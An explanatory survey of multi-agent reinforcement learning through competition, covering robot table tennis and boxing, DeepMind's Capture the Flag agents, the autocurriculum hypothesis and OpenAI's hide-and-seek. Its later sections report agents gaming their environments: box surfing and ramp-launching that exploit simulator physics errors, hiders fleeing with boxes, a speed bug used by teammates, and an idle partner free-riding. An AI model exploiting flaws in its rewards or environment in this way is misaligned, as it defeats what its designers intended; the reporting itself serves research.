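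Humanoid robots fall too easily to learn this way, so researchers usually give them a set of movements before competition starts. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, used table tennis to separate learning movements from learning to compete. Their simulated robots first learned to hit a ball to a requested spot, then improved by playing rallies with random target spots. The rallies worked better than the same amount of extra practice with machine-served balls. The researchers then froze the strokes and used self-play to train only the choice among nine target areas.

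In simulation, the resulting strategy won 89 per cent of points against a player with identical strokes that always aimed for the centre, and 73 per cent against one that always aimed as far from its opponent as possible. Because the strokes were identical, these results give an unusually clear measure of what competition added. The strategy tended to play away from the opponent and away from its own previous target, although no reward term favoured either. A real robot using it beat a recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9, but it was tested against only that one person.

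In boxing, *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from about half an hour of professional boxers' recorded movements, counting mirrored copies. The robots practised on a stationary target before fighting each other. Robots that skipped this practice hardly landed a punch, and those that did nothing further lost 95 per cent of simulated bouts to the fully trained version. The fully trained version also won 84 per cent of bouts against a policy trained against a fixed opponent. In self-play, robots trained against an average of past behaviour beat those trained against the latest opponent in 76 per cent of bouts, and those trained against random past opponents in 69 per cent.

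The January version of the paper, also called *RoboStriker* (2026), lists dodging a punch and hitting back among the emergent tactics. Since the recordings included both punches and defensive moves, the robots probably learned from competition only when to use them.

*X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the averaging with a growing population of separate policies, each trained to beat a mixture of earlier ones. The system works on four kinds of robot and won 97.6 per cent of 16,384 simulated bouts against RoboStriker. However, RoboStriker lost by falling over in 91 per cent of all bouts, so the score mainly reflects better balance. When both sides had the same movement controller, the population method won 64 per cent of bouts against an averaging method.

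In 18 rounds on real robots, no robot fell, either by losing its balance or from a punch. The robots were idle about half of the time when using the X-Box strategy, partly because they stopped whenever the tracking system lost them. Their policies choose from 17 commands, including six punches and four dodges. More competition can only improve how such robots use these commands, because the training never changes the movements themselves.

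## Capture the Flag: teamwork learned by a population of agents, 2018

The simulated wrestlers, footballers and boxers spent much of their training learning to control a body. In the video game Capture the Flag, a player moves by pressing buttons, and the difficulty is in navigating, remembering where things are and playing alongside a partner. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents together on this game in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). *Science* published the work in 2019.

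### The game

DeepMind used a less violent-looking version of Quake III Arena, a shooting game from 1999. Two teams of two start at opposite ends of a map, each with a flag at its base. A player scores by touching the other team's flag, carrying it home and running into their own flag. Players can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. A team can score only while its own flag is at its base, so attackers need someone to guard it or bring it back.

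A program generated a new maze for each indoor match, and outdoor matches used about a thousand hilly landscapes. Each agent saw only its own view, as an 84-by-84-pixel image, 15 times a second. Each time, it chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Teammates could not send each other messages, and each agent learned from its own experience.

### Thirty agents with rewards of their own

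Each player makes 4,500 choices in a match, which ends in a single result. Agents that trained by self-play on that result alone learned nothing. The usual remedy is to give points for useful events, and Quake has a points system for events such as capturing the flag (6 points), picking it up (1) and tagging an opponent who has it (2). But points that suit human players may not be the best for teaching an agent to win.

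Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own rewards for 13 kinds of event, including being tagged and a teammate's capture. The starting amounts were random, but the researchers chose the signs, so each agent was initially rewarded for captures by its own team and penalised for captures by the other team. The agents' final goal did come from one signal per match, but people had already listed the events that mattered and decided which were good. *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's later account (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), describes the agents as learning everything from that one signal.

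Training then worked on two levels. Reinforcement learning changed each agent's policy to earn more of its own rewards, while a method called population-based training changed the rewards to win more matches. The method comes from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). It trains many networks at once, and weak ones copy strong ones with small random changes. In Capture the Flag, the cycle went like this:

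1. The system picked an agent at random, then three others, favouring those of similar strength. If p was the chance that the first agent would beat another, that other agent's weight in the draw was proportional to e^(−18(p − 0.5)²). An equal was about seven times as likely to be picked as an agent the first would beat five times in six.
2. The four agents split into two teams at random and played. Each learned from its own view of the match.
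3. From time to time, the system compared two agents' ratings. If one was sufficiently weaker, it discarded its policy and took over the other's, along with the other's rewards and training settings.
4. Each copied reward had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, as did most of the settings. The agent then played 1,000 games before it could change them again.

Each agent played about 450,000 games, or about four years of continuous play. The agents' rewards for picking up the enemy flag were large early on but later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

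A population offers more varied partners and opponents than self-play does, but copying reduces that variety, because agents descended from the same ancestor tend to play alike. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as a limitation of the method. They also call the copying greedy, because it favours the agents that are currently ahead. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the example of the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each update. Good hand-made schedules often keep this rate high for much of training, and population-based training can produce worse networks than those schedules do. The method is still useful well beyond games. Li, Dalibard and colleagues used it for a system that synthesises human speech in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019).

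The agents also had a memory that worked at two speeds. One network updated at every step and another every 5 to 20 steps (a third of a second to 1.3 seconds). The slower network predicted the faster one's internal state, and training penalised departures from the prediction. This encouraged an agent to keep doing the same thing unless a change improved its results. A separate store held records of earlier moments in the match. By the end of training, agents mostly looked up the moments when they had entered the two bases.

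### How much self-play achieved without the rest

Self-play with Quake's standard points produced competent players, but their rating levelled off below that of strong human players. The full agents passed average humans after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000.

Jaderberg and colleagues also removed the opponents and counted how many flags two copies of the same agent brought back to their base in a match. They called this game "fetch".

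| Players | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, Quake's points | 9 |
| Scripted bots supplied with Quake | 14 |
| Population, Quake's points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards and two-speed memory | 37 |
| Evolved rewards, trained only on fetch | 30 |
| Evolved rewards and two-speed memory, trained only on fetch | 44 |

Each addition helped, although the comparison is somewhat unfair to self-play. In self-play, all four players were copies of the current policy, without the older versions that had stabilized the wrestlers' training. Moving to a population gave the agents more varied teammates and opponents, but they also began copying each other's training settings, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the variety.

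The last two rows are more relevant to competition. Agents that had never faced an opponent were better at fetch than otherwise identical agents that had trained in full matches. Finding flags and carrying them home is much of Capture the Flag, and agents can evidently learn to do it without an opponent.

### The tournament with human players

Forty people experienced in first-person games played in five groups of eight. After two practice games against bots, each played seven games in random teams, with both people and agents as teammates and opponents. The players did not know which others were agents and could not talk to one another. The mazes were new to everyone.

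No pair of humans beat a pair of agents. On average, a human pair captured 16 fewer flags per game than an agent pair. A human with an agent as partner beat two agents 5 per cent of the time. According to PCGamesN, the agents finished with an Elo rating just under 1600, compared with just over 1300 for good human players and around 1050 for average ones. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, so at 1600 and 1300 each, two agents are 600 points ahead of two good players and should win 97 per cent of the time.

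The agents had faster reactions and better aim than humans. When an opponent came into view, they tried to tag it after 258 milliseconds on average, against 559 for humans, and 80 per cent of their attempts succeeded, against 48 per cent for humans. But they saw the game at low resolution and almost never tagged anyone at long range, where humans made 17 per cent of their tags.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the effect of aim by cancelling some of the agents' successful tags. With accuracy cut to 40 per cent, the agents' chance of winning fell from about 100 to 90 per cent. Slower tagging made no difference up to an average of 375 milliseconds, but at 448 milliseconds their win rate was 85 per cent. The opponents in these tests were scripted bots of middling skill, so the results are weak evidence of how the slowed agents would have done against people.

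For the 2019 version of the work, Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21 per cent of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12 per cent. The delayed agents made about as many tags as the humans did, so tagging more often cannot explain their wins. *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players* (Lu, 2019) reports the delay alongside the 16-flag margin, but that margin comes from the 2018 preprint, before the delayed agents were trained.

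Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) use chess, Go, StarCraft and the team game Dota 2 in *Leveling the Playing Field* to argue that no contest between people and programs can be completely fair. Jaderberg and colleagues largely concede this for action games. The agents with delayed reactions are still good evidence that quick reactions did not fully explain the agents' success, though the delay did not make agents and people alike.

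In a more revealing test, two professional games testers played against the agents and could talk to each other during games. On newly generated maps, even after 12 hours of practice, they won only 25 per cent of games and drew 6 per cent. On one complicated map that stayed the same, they were winning consistently after six hours because they had mapped the agents' usual routes and planned their captures to avoid them. The agents were no longer learning, so they kept to the same routes. If training had continued against the testers, those routes would have become a weakness for the agents to correct. IEEE Spectrum noted that the testers' success on the fixed map was reported in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* paper itself.

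### Looking for teamwork in the recordings

A team can win without its members working together, so Jaderberg and colleagues studied recordings of matches to find out what the agents were doing. They cut the recordings into two-second clips and described each moment by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent was in, whether its teammate was visible and who had each flag. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a statistical method sorted the clips into 32 groups. The researchers recognised familiar tactics in some of the groups.

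Early in training, agents began camping in the enemy base, waiting for the flag to reappear after a capture. About midway, they often followed a teammate, but they mostly stopped doing so later. Towards the end, they returned to defending their home base as their penalty for conceding captures grew. Their behaviour was closest to that of humans after 200,000 games, soon after they had overtaken the strong human players. Over the remaining 250,000 games, they continued to improve while their behaviour became less similar to that of humans.

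The researchers chose the 56 facts used in the automatic sorting, and several concern teammates and bases, so groups about teammates and bases were likely. The recordings also came from matches against scripted bots. They show that the agents' habits changed during training, but not that one tactic provoked the next. Some of the change may have come from the evolving rewards, which plainly encouraged defence. Following a teammate was the only one of the three behaviours that the agents gave up. It is also the clearest case of emergent behaviour, because the agents were not rewarded for staying close.

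The researchers also trained simple classifiers to answer 200 yes-or-no questions about the game from the activity of an agent's network. On whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the classifiers scored 91 per cent for the full agent and 70 per cent for the self-play agent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agents' networks represented their own base first and their teammate's situation relatively late. One artificial neuron in the trained agent was active only when its teammate held the flag. These results show that the information was available to the agent, but not that the agent used it to decide what to do.

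### Cooperation, or a habit that wins?

The AI researcher Mark Riedl doubted that the agents collaborated as people do. He said in PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* that each agent responds individually to what it sees, whereas human players can consult one another. Jaderberg declined to define teamwork, according to Futurism's *Pwning Your Friends*, but pointed out that camping in the enemy base only works if an agent can rely on its teammates, since one of them has to take the first flag home before another appears.

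A camping agent seems to depend on its partner without needing any idea of what the partner intends. It could learn to wait in the opponents' base just because doing so has usually worked. The tournament ratings don't resolve this question either, because adding up the members' ratings assumes that a good partner is equally good for everyone. Fetch is a better test, but its score reflects both cooperation and navigation, and no one reported how many flags a single agent could collect alone.

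The way agents were paired affected their behavior. Jaderberg told Lu that when DeepMind first trained them in fixed pairs, one partner sometimes sat in a corner and did nothing. This makes sense if an agent earns rewards for its teammate's captures. Random pairing made idleness a less reliable strategy, because the next partner might not do all the work. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games*, the agents also found that they could help each other through a bug that gave a player a burst of speed when a teammate shot it in the back.

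People in the tournament rated the agents as more collaborative than human teammates, but the ratings may partly reflect the agents' skill. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) raises this objection to the human-agent teams in Capture the Flag and Dota, where a strong player can help a team without coordinating well. A partner's unexpected move can ruin a joint plan, whereas an opponent's unexpected mistake in a two-player zero-sum game can only help an agent that plays perfectly.

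Games in which all players share one score lack the benefits of competition. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) notes that agents trained in a population can work with people in competitive team games but are poor partners for unfamiliar people in purely cooperative ones. Without an opposing side, the whole population is rewarded for settling on the same conventions, and its members become nearly as uniform as copies in self-play. The paper proposes training the partners separately from different random starting points, so they develop different habits, and then training a new agent to work with all of them. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) still uses a similar idea, with 16 partners of different styles and skill levels.

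## The autocurriculum hypothesis, 2019

In Capture the Flag, people had still designed the world in which the agents competed. In 2019, Thore Graepel, who had worked on that project, joined Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Marc Lanctot to propose a more general source of new problems. Their paper, which they called a manifesto, contains no new experiment and draws on biology and anthropology as much as on machine learning.

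### The problem problem

"Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to a wide range of complex environments. By this definition, an agent that learns alone can become only as clever as its environments require, so researchers who want cleverer agents must keep building new environments. Building them is slow, much like designing video games, and the paper calls this bottleneck the "problem problem".

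Evolution has no such bottleneck, because one species' innovations change the environment for others. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many later organisms came to depend on it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that learning agents could similarly give one another problems to solve.

The basic unit of the hypothesis is the challenge, a change in how much one policy is worth compared with others. Suppose a simulated goalkeeper can stand still or dive. While the kicker always misses, both policies do equally well, so the goalkeeper has no reason to learn to dive. Once the kicker learns to hit the corners, standing might save one shot in ten and diving four in ten, which gives the goalkeeper a reason to learn. A challenge can also be an opportunity, as when an animal reaches an uninhabited island and can feed in ways that competitors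 prevented on the mainland.

A goalkeeper's decision to dive is a strategic choice, but the goalkeeper must also learn the sequence of joint movements that makes up a dive, which Leibo and colleagues call the implementation. Implementation is trivial in rock-paper-scissors, since anyone can play paper. In a game with bodies or long sequences of actions, each change in an opponent's strategy can require an agent to learn something difficult, which may be a skill it would never have found alone.

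Agents in a strategic cycle can also return to old strategies but carry them out with new movements. The manifesto counts this as repeating the same challenges. That seems a little strict, because a goalkeeper that goes back to diving and does it much better than before has learned something.

### Exploration by exploitation

A reinforcement learning agent usually faces a trade-off between exploiting what has worked best so far and exploring alternatives that look worse. One way to encourage exploration is intrinsic motivation, which rewards the agent for novelty or surprise instead of for achieving an outside goal. Leibo and colleagues describe another way, "exploration by exploitation", in which an agent that only pursues reward still meets new situations because the other agents have changed and its old behaviour no longer works. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues later added that this helps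 direct exploration, whereas the designer of an intrinsically motivated agent still has to decide the direction.

Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried this out. They named their method after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. In their experiments, a species is a set of agents that share one neural network, and its members live on many "islands", each a separate copy of the same game. The share of a species on island i is

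μ_i = e^(w_i) / Σ_j e^(w_j)

where w_i is an adjustable weight. Leaving out a term that keeps some members on every island, the weight changes after each episode by

α μ_i (φ_i − φ̄)

Here φ_i is the average reward of the species' members on that island, φ̄ is their average across all islands, and α sets the speed. An island where the species does better than average therefore becomes more crowded, and the behaviour that worked there may stop working. The total number of agents stays fixed to limit computation, so the process is closer to migration than to population growth.

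One test was a game in which a young clam swims around a grid of 36 by 60 cells and sees only the part near it. At any moment it can settle permanently, grow a shell and collect food for the rest of the 250 steps. Rich feeding patches lie more than ten steps away. A lone clam that settles near its starting point at step t collects roughly (250 − t) times its feeding rate, so settling one step earlier always yields slightly more food. It therefore learns by trial and error to settle immediately, and never finds the patches.

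When many clams start together, those whose shells touch get no reward, so they have to spread out. In a large enough crowd, some reach the patches. The researchers then tested the trained agents alone. Agents from populations of changing size swam straight to a patch. Agents that had always trained alone never learned to do this, and a reward for curiosity produced only occasional discoveries. Agents from a fixed population of 32 also learned to use the patches, but apparently less consistently, and they later went back to settling at once.

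This is good evidence that agents can learn a skill by competing with rivals and still benefit from it once the rivals are gone. The wrestling experiments did not isolate this effect. But the researchers designed a game in which crowding pushes agents towards the patches. The fixed population's partial success also suggests that crowding led to the discovery and that the changing numbers of agents mainly made it more reliable. Once the agents had found the best solution, they had nothing more to learn from the game.

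In a second game, agents ate two kinds of shrub that suppressed each other's growth. An agent earned more for each successive shrub of the same kind, which rewarded specialising, and specialists in different kinds helped each other by clearing the competing plants. Populations of four species earned more than populations of one, both in total and per agent. A single species would have had to fit both specialities into one network, along with a way to choose between them. The agents benefited from this division of labour without an arms race. The researchers acknowledged that population sizes may rise and fall indefinitely without producing any progress.

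### Rivals outside and free riders inside

Leibo and colleagues call a challenge exogenous if it comes from outside the agent or group that has to adapt, as when a rival changes strategy. An endogenous challenge comes from conflict or poor coordination within a group. Cancer is an example, because cancerous cells multiply at the expense of the body they belong to.

The main example is the overuse of a shared resource. In a village where 100 herders share a pasture, an extra cow might earn its owner 1 unit but eat grass worth 2 units to the village, or 0.02 per herder. Each herder gains 0.98 by adding a cow, but if all 100 add one, each loses 1. One herder's restraint makes almost no difference, so the village needs a rule, such as a fine of 2 units for each extra cow.

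Somebody then has to enforce the rule, which takes effort but benefits everyone, so each herder would prefer to leave it to the others. The village can hire watchmen, but they may take bribes, and then someone has to supervise them. Each solution creates another problem, so a group can generate an autocurriculum without any outside rival. Competition between groups can help with these problems, because groups that cooperate well internally tend to win.

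Experiments support only the beginning of this chain. Leibo and colleagues cite simulations from 2018 in which some agents learned to punish others for overusing a resource. They list a formal version of the argument, and experiments that could refute it, as open questions. The chain might also be short, because each problem could be smaller than the one before. For example, ten watchmen might be able to supervise 100 herders, and one inspector might be able to supervise the ten watchmen. Leibo and colleagues accept that some groups may escape the chain where detecting rule-breaking takes little effort, but argue that it often takes a lot.

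Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, raise the same problem for AI systems that make decisions about hiring or sentencing. They suggest that AI systems in different branches of government and in private companies should check one another. They also state that primate intelligence grew with group size and not with how difficult the habitat was, but this is too confident because studies of primate brains conflict.

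### Long memory as a way out

Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to solve the "problem problem", and answer, "Perhaps not." One reason is that autocurricula may fall into cycles. Another is that other animals also have rivals and free riders, but have not matched human achievements such as reaching the moon.

They propose that humans escaped going in circles because of their exceptionally long cultural memory. A society that remembers an old trick and how to counter it is unlikely to fall for it again, much as training against saved opponents helps keep an agent from repeating old cycles. They also describe a feedback loop in which a growing population competes harder for resources, somebody invents a better technique, others copy it, and the population grows again. Larger populations also forget less, since a craft is less likely to disappear when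 one expert dies.

The other loop is more speculative. Groups punish their most violent members, sometimes by killing them, and over many generations people become less aggressive and more tolerant of strangers. This tolerance may create opportunities for better communication and eventually language. Better communication then makes it easier to agree on whom to punish.

Laboratory studies support parts of the first loop. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) reviews experiments in which people copied and modified objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets, then passed them on. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk to each other, and in larger or partially connected groups.

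Cook, Lu and colleagues, including Hughes and Leibo, tested the idea on learning agents in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024). Each new generation could watch an agent from the previous one, but less often as training continued. In one task, the agents had to learn a fixed sequence of digits. After one round of passing on what they had learned, they outperformed an agent that had trained alone for the length of five generations. In another version, agents that had practised with very accurate demonstrators improved less over the generations, probably because they relied too much on the demonstrators.

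These tasks had fixed best answers, so memory helped the agents approach a solution but gave them no new problems. The same was true of the rock-paper-scissors learner, which remembered every past round and invented nothing. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, makes a related distinction. People can improve techniques that use known natural effects, as they might by making better bows, or they can find new effects to use, as they might by making the first gun. Derex argues that human culture is open-ended because people find new effects. If so, long memory may be necessary, but it isn't sufficient. It also isn't uniquely human, since homing pigeons and other birds can improve their routes over generations, as Cook and colleagues mention.

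### A weak claim and a strong one

The autocurriculum hypothesis combines two claims. The weak claim is that competition can supply a useful curriculum. To test it, researchers need to train the same kind of agent for the same time with and without adapting rivals, then measure its skill in a way that doesn't depend on its current opponent. The experiments with Hillis's sorting networks, the racing drones and the clams come fairly close to this, and their results support the claim. But training with competition doesn't always work better, as the fetch results in Capture the Flag showed.

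The strong claim is that competition can keep producing new skills without end. No finite experiment can prove this, but researchers can check whether new skills keep appearing when they extend the training and enlarge the world and the neural networks. They also need a definition of "new". Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer one based on an observer who watches a system up to time t and then predicts what it will produce at a later time T. If ℓ(t, T) is the observer's expected error, the system is open-ended when two conditions hold:

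- Novelty: for every T there is a later time T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), so something harder to predict always lies ahead.
- Learnability: if the observer watches until a later time t′, still before T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T), so watching for longer helps.

A learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors lacks novelty, because an observer can soon predict every future move. If a television jumps between unrelated channels, seeing the earlier ones doesn't help the observer predict the next, so it fails on learnability. Under the definition, a system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a vast range of generated tasks and showed less and less novelty after about a month.

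They count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that could beat people who had studied its earlier ones, though it learned only Go. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent must face harder tasks and also acquire skills it can reuse across different kinds of task. Without such skills, self-play may produce only a collection of fragile tricks.

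Leibo had become more cautious by 2023, when he, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues first published an account of "compounding innovation", in which each discovery makes further ones possible. They write that multi-agent algorithms "still fail" at this. Besides the limits of arms races, they point out that population pressure often leaves cooperative solutions out of reach, and that agents cannot learn a behaviour by imitation until some other agent has it. They propose combining these mechanisms and others, letting some emerge and building some in by hand. The combination may work, but the failure of each mechanism on its own is not evidence that it will.

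The strong claim still has supporters. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) argue that an autocurriculum can in theory grow without bound, limited only by the available strategies and the agents' capacity to learn. The first limit can be severe, since a game like rock-paper-scissors has only three moves. They think earlier experiments were too simple socially, because agents were either rivals or members of fixed teams. In their system each agent has artificial genes, and its reward includes a share of every other agent's reward in proportion to the genes they share. Two agents that share three genes out of four will cooperate if three quarters of the benefit to the one helped exceeds the reward given up by the one helping. So far they have tested this only in prisoner's dilemmas, where it produced the expected cooperation,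 and the arms race they hope for is still a hypothesis.

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger simulation, described in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, in which agents received no reward. The agents ate, reproduced with random changes to their networks, and died, in populations that reached more than 60,000. In one world, agents that wandered inland died of thirst and left their nutrients on the beach. Agents with a compass eventually learned to go inland, eat and return to the water. This happened in every run of the three largest versions of that world, but less reliably in the smaller ones.

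In the run that Bejjani and colleagues describe in detail, the agents began making these trips after about 150,000 steps and had cleared the beach by 200,000. The population then changed little for the remaining 1.8 million steps. The larger worlds made a discovery more reliable, but in this run it did not lead to a series of further discoveries. The agents had small networks and no memory, so agents with larger networks and memory might have kept developing for longer.

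Leibo and Graepel returned to the subject with other DeepMind researchers in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026). They list autocurricula among the weak forms of self-improvement that AI systems already use, and suggest that agents interacting in simulations could provide training data when human writing runs short. They leave open whether such processes will accelerate or fizzle out. The processes might fizzle out because nobody knows how to produce reliable tests of general ability as fast as the systems improve. The same difficulty already affects language models that train on problems they set themselves. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), these models collapse by default if the filtering of training data or the grounding of rewards fails.

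## OpenAI's hide-and-seek: the game and its six stages

Six months after Leibo and colleagues published their manifesto, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described agents that seemed to do what it predicted. The agents competed among boxes and ramps that they could move, so each side could change the other's surroundings, which the wrestlers and the Capture the Flag players could not do. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that Leibo saw the game as a robust example of innovation through competition.

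### The rules

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers on a square floor, among walls and rooms that vary from game to game. The arena also holds two ramps and three to nine boxes. An agent can turn, and it moves by applying a force to itself along the floor. It can grab an object close in front of it, and the object then moves with the agent until the agent lets go. It can also lock an object in place, and only the team that locked the object can unlock it.

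An agent sees whatever is in front of it and in its line of sight. It also has distance sensors, similar to the lidar on a self-driving car, that detect nearby surfaces.

A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 of them (40 per cent) the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the furniture. At each of the other 144 steps, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. If the hiders stay hidden for k of the 144 steps, their total is

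k − (144 − k) = 2k − 144

If all the hiders are hidden for 100 steps, they finish with a score of +56 and the seekers with −56. The hiders get the point for a step only if every one of them is hidden, so a shelter that covers just two of three hiders doesn't improve their score.

An agent that goes too far outside the play area loses 10 points, as much as its team earns from ten steps of hiding. Apart from that penalty, the game is zero-sum between the teams.

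### How the agents trained

All the hiders and seekers used the same neural network, which learned both sides of the game through self-play. Each agent acted on its own observations and memory of the game so far. Baker and colleagues found that agents with separate networks also went through all six stages, but needed more games.

The network treats each box, ramp and agent as a separate item. It uses attention, which language models use to relate the words in a text, to calculate how much weight to give each item. This lets the same network process three boxes or nine, listed in any order. The program hides any item out of the agent's sight.

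Baker and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. It also limits how far one batch of games can change the action's probability, so a few lucky games cannot overturn the policy. If the limit is 20 per cent, for instance, an update that raises an action's probability from 0.10 gains nothing by going above 0.12.

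PPO needs a second network, called the value function, to predict how much reward is still to come. During training, the value function receives all the information about the game, including whatever is hidden from the agent. Suppose a hider is sitting behind a box while a seeker comes round the other side. The hider cannot tell that it is about to lose points, but the value function already predicts the loss, so PPO does not attribute it to whatever the hider happened to do last. Agents choose their actions without the value function, so they never get this extra information during a game.

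None of these methods was new, and the experiment is interesting mostly for what the agents did. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he was "rather skeptical" about the work's usefulness after the successes in Dota and StarCraft.

### Six stages in 458 million games

The table shows roughly when each strategy appeared. The first five times come from Baker and colleagues. The last comes from Quanta Magazine, which puts box surfing slightly later than they do, at almost 390 million games.

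| Stage | Learned by | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both sides | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | 458 million |

The agents began by moving at random. The reward for seeing or staying unseen was enough for seekers to learn to chase and hiders to learn to run. But running is a poor defence, because a seeker only has to keep a hider in view, not catch it.

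This gave the hiders an incentive to block the seekers' view instead of just running away. After about 25 million games, they used the preparation time to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them there. A seeker outside a closed shelter loses a point at every step, however well it chases.

The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump in. This probably took so long because a seeker gets no reward for completing only part of the sequence.

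The hiders responded within 10 million games. They already knew how to drag and lock boxes. While the seekers were still frozen, the hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them, or pulled them inside the shelter.

The researchers thought this would be the last stage. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so the seekers seemed to have lost their only way in. No further stage appeared for the next 270 million games, more than twice as many as in all the training before that. Then the seekers learned to ride on boxes, which the researchers called box surfing.

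The hiders defended themselves by locking all the boxes, including ones they did not need, before building their shelter. Locking spare boxes took time away from building the shelter, so it was wasted effort until seekers could use those boxes. This is a challenge in Leibo and colleagues' sense, because the seekers' new skill changed the value of one of the hiders' options.

### How a seeker surfs

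Suppose the hiders have shut themselves in and locked both ramps at the edge of the arena, but left one box loose. At step 97, the seekers can start moving, and one of them drags the loose box to a locked ramp. Locked ramps can't be moved, but seekers can still climb them, so this one climbs up and moves onto the top of the box.

The seeker then grabs the box it is standing on and pushes itself towards the shelter, and the box slides along with it. From there it can see over the walls, and when it reaches the shelter it can drop inside, where the hiders are.

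A person could not travel this way. To push yourself forward while standing on a box, you have to push backwards on the box with your feet, and the two forces cancel out. In the simulator, the command to move applies a force to the agent's body from outside, whether or not the agent is on the ground. While the agent holds the box, the two move together, with acceleration

a = (F − f) / (m + M)

where F is the force from the agent's command, f is the friction between the box and the floor, m is the agent's mass and M is the box's. In effect the agent has a small jet engine strapped to its back. This makes no visible difference when it is moving across the floor, which may be why nobody noticed the problem.

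### Running away with a box, and other exploits

Without the penalty for leaving the play area, hiders would occasionally pick up a box and run away with it forever, according to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about AI systems surprising their makers, describe similar behavior in early versions of the game that had no boundary, where hiders ran off holding a wall to shield themselves.

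The hiders also dealt with the ramps more permanently by removing them from the game. Benson explains in a 2019 report for the magazine Inverse that they pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. Seekers learned that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

These last two tricks relied on errors in the simulated physics. A simulator usually calculates motion in small time steps, so two solid objects can end up overlapping slightly, and the correction may throw one of them upwards or out on the wrong side. When agents ran away with a box, the simulator worked as designed, but the designers had not foreseen everything the design allowed. The same is true of surfing, although it also depends on a law of motion that is false in the real world.

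### Checking what the agents had learned

Plotting the reward during training gives little information about what the agents in hide-and-seek are doing. As with Cliff and Miller's pursuers and evaders, the reward can stay the same whether both sides are improving or neither is. The reward curve was fairly smooth even while the agents' behaviour changed a great deal.

Ratings such as Elo are a partial solution, because they can show that newer agents beat older ones. But OpenAI points out that they don't distinguish a new strategy from a better performance of an old one. A seeker that pushes a ramp into place twice as fast will gain rating points even though its strategy hasn't changed.

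In three training runs with different random starts, Baker and colleagues recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of each were locked, both during the preparation phase and over the whole game. When the hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked boxes more during preparation. Ramp defence should increase the number of ramps locked in that phase, and surf defence should increase the number of locked boxes.

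Surfing is harder to detect this way because a box can move just as far after step 96 with a seeker pushing it as with a seeker on top of it. To tell the two apart, Baker and colleagues drew the paths of the agents and objects in individual games from each stage, including one in which a seeker surfed. That drawing is good evidence that surfing occurred, but it doesn't show how common it was.

The statistics and drawings are solid evidence that the agents' behaviour changed as the researchers described. They are less informative about how well each strategy worked, and the reward is still useful for judging that. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, so either locking did not fully stop surfing or the seekers were also improving in other ways. The sixth stage is the last the researchers identified, but the two sides had not reached a balance.

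### Did the hiders divide the work?

The hiders have only 96 steps to deal with the ramps and build a shelter. *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), a news report reprinted by the World Economic Forum, describes one hider going on "ramp patrol" while the other prepared the fort, because there was often too little time for both to look for ramps.

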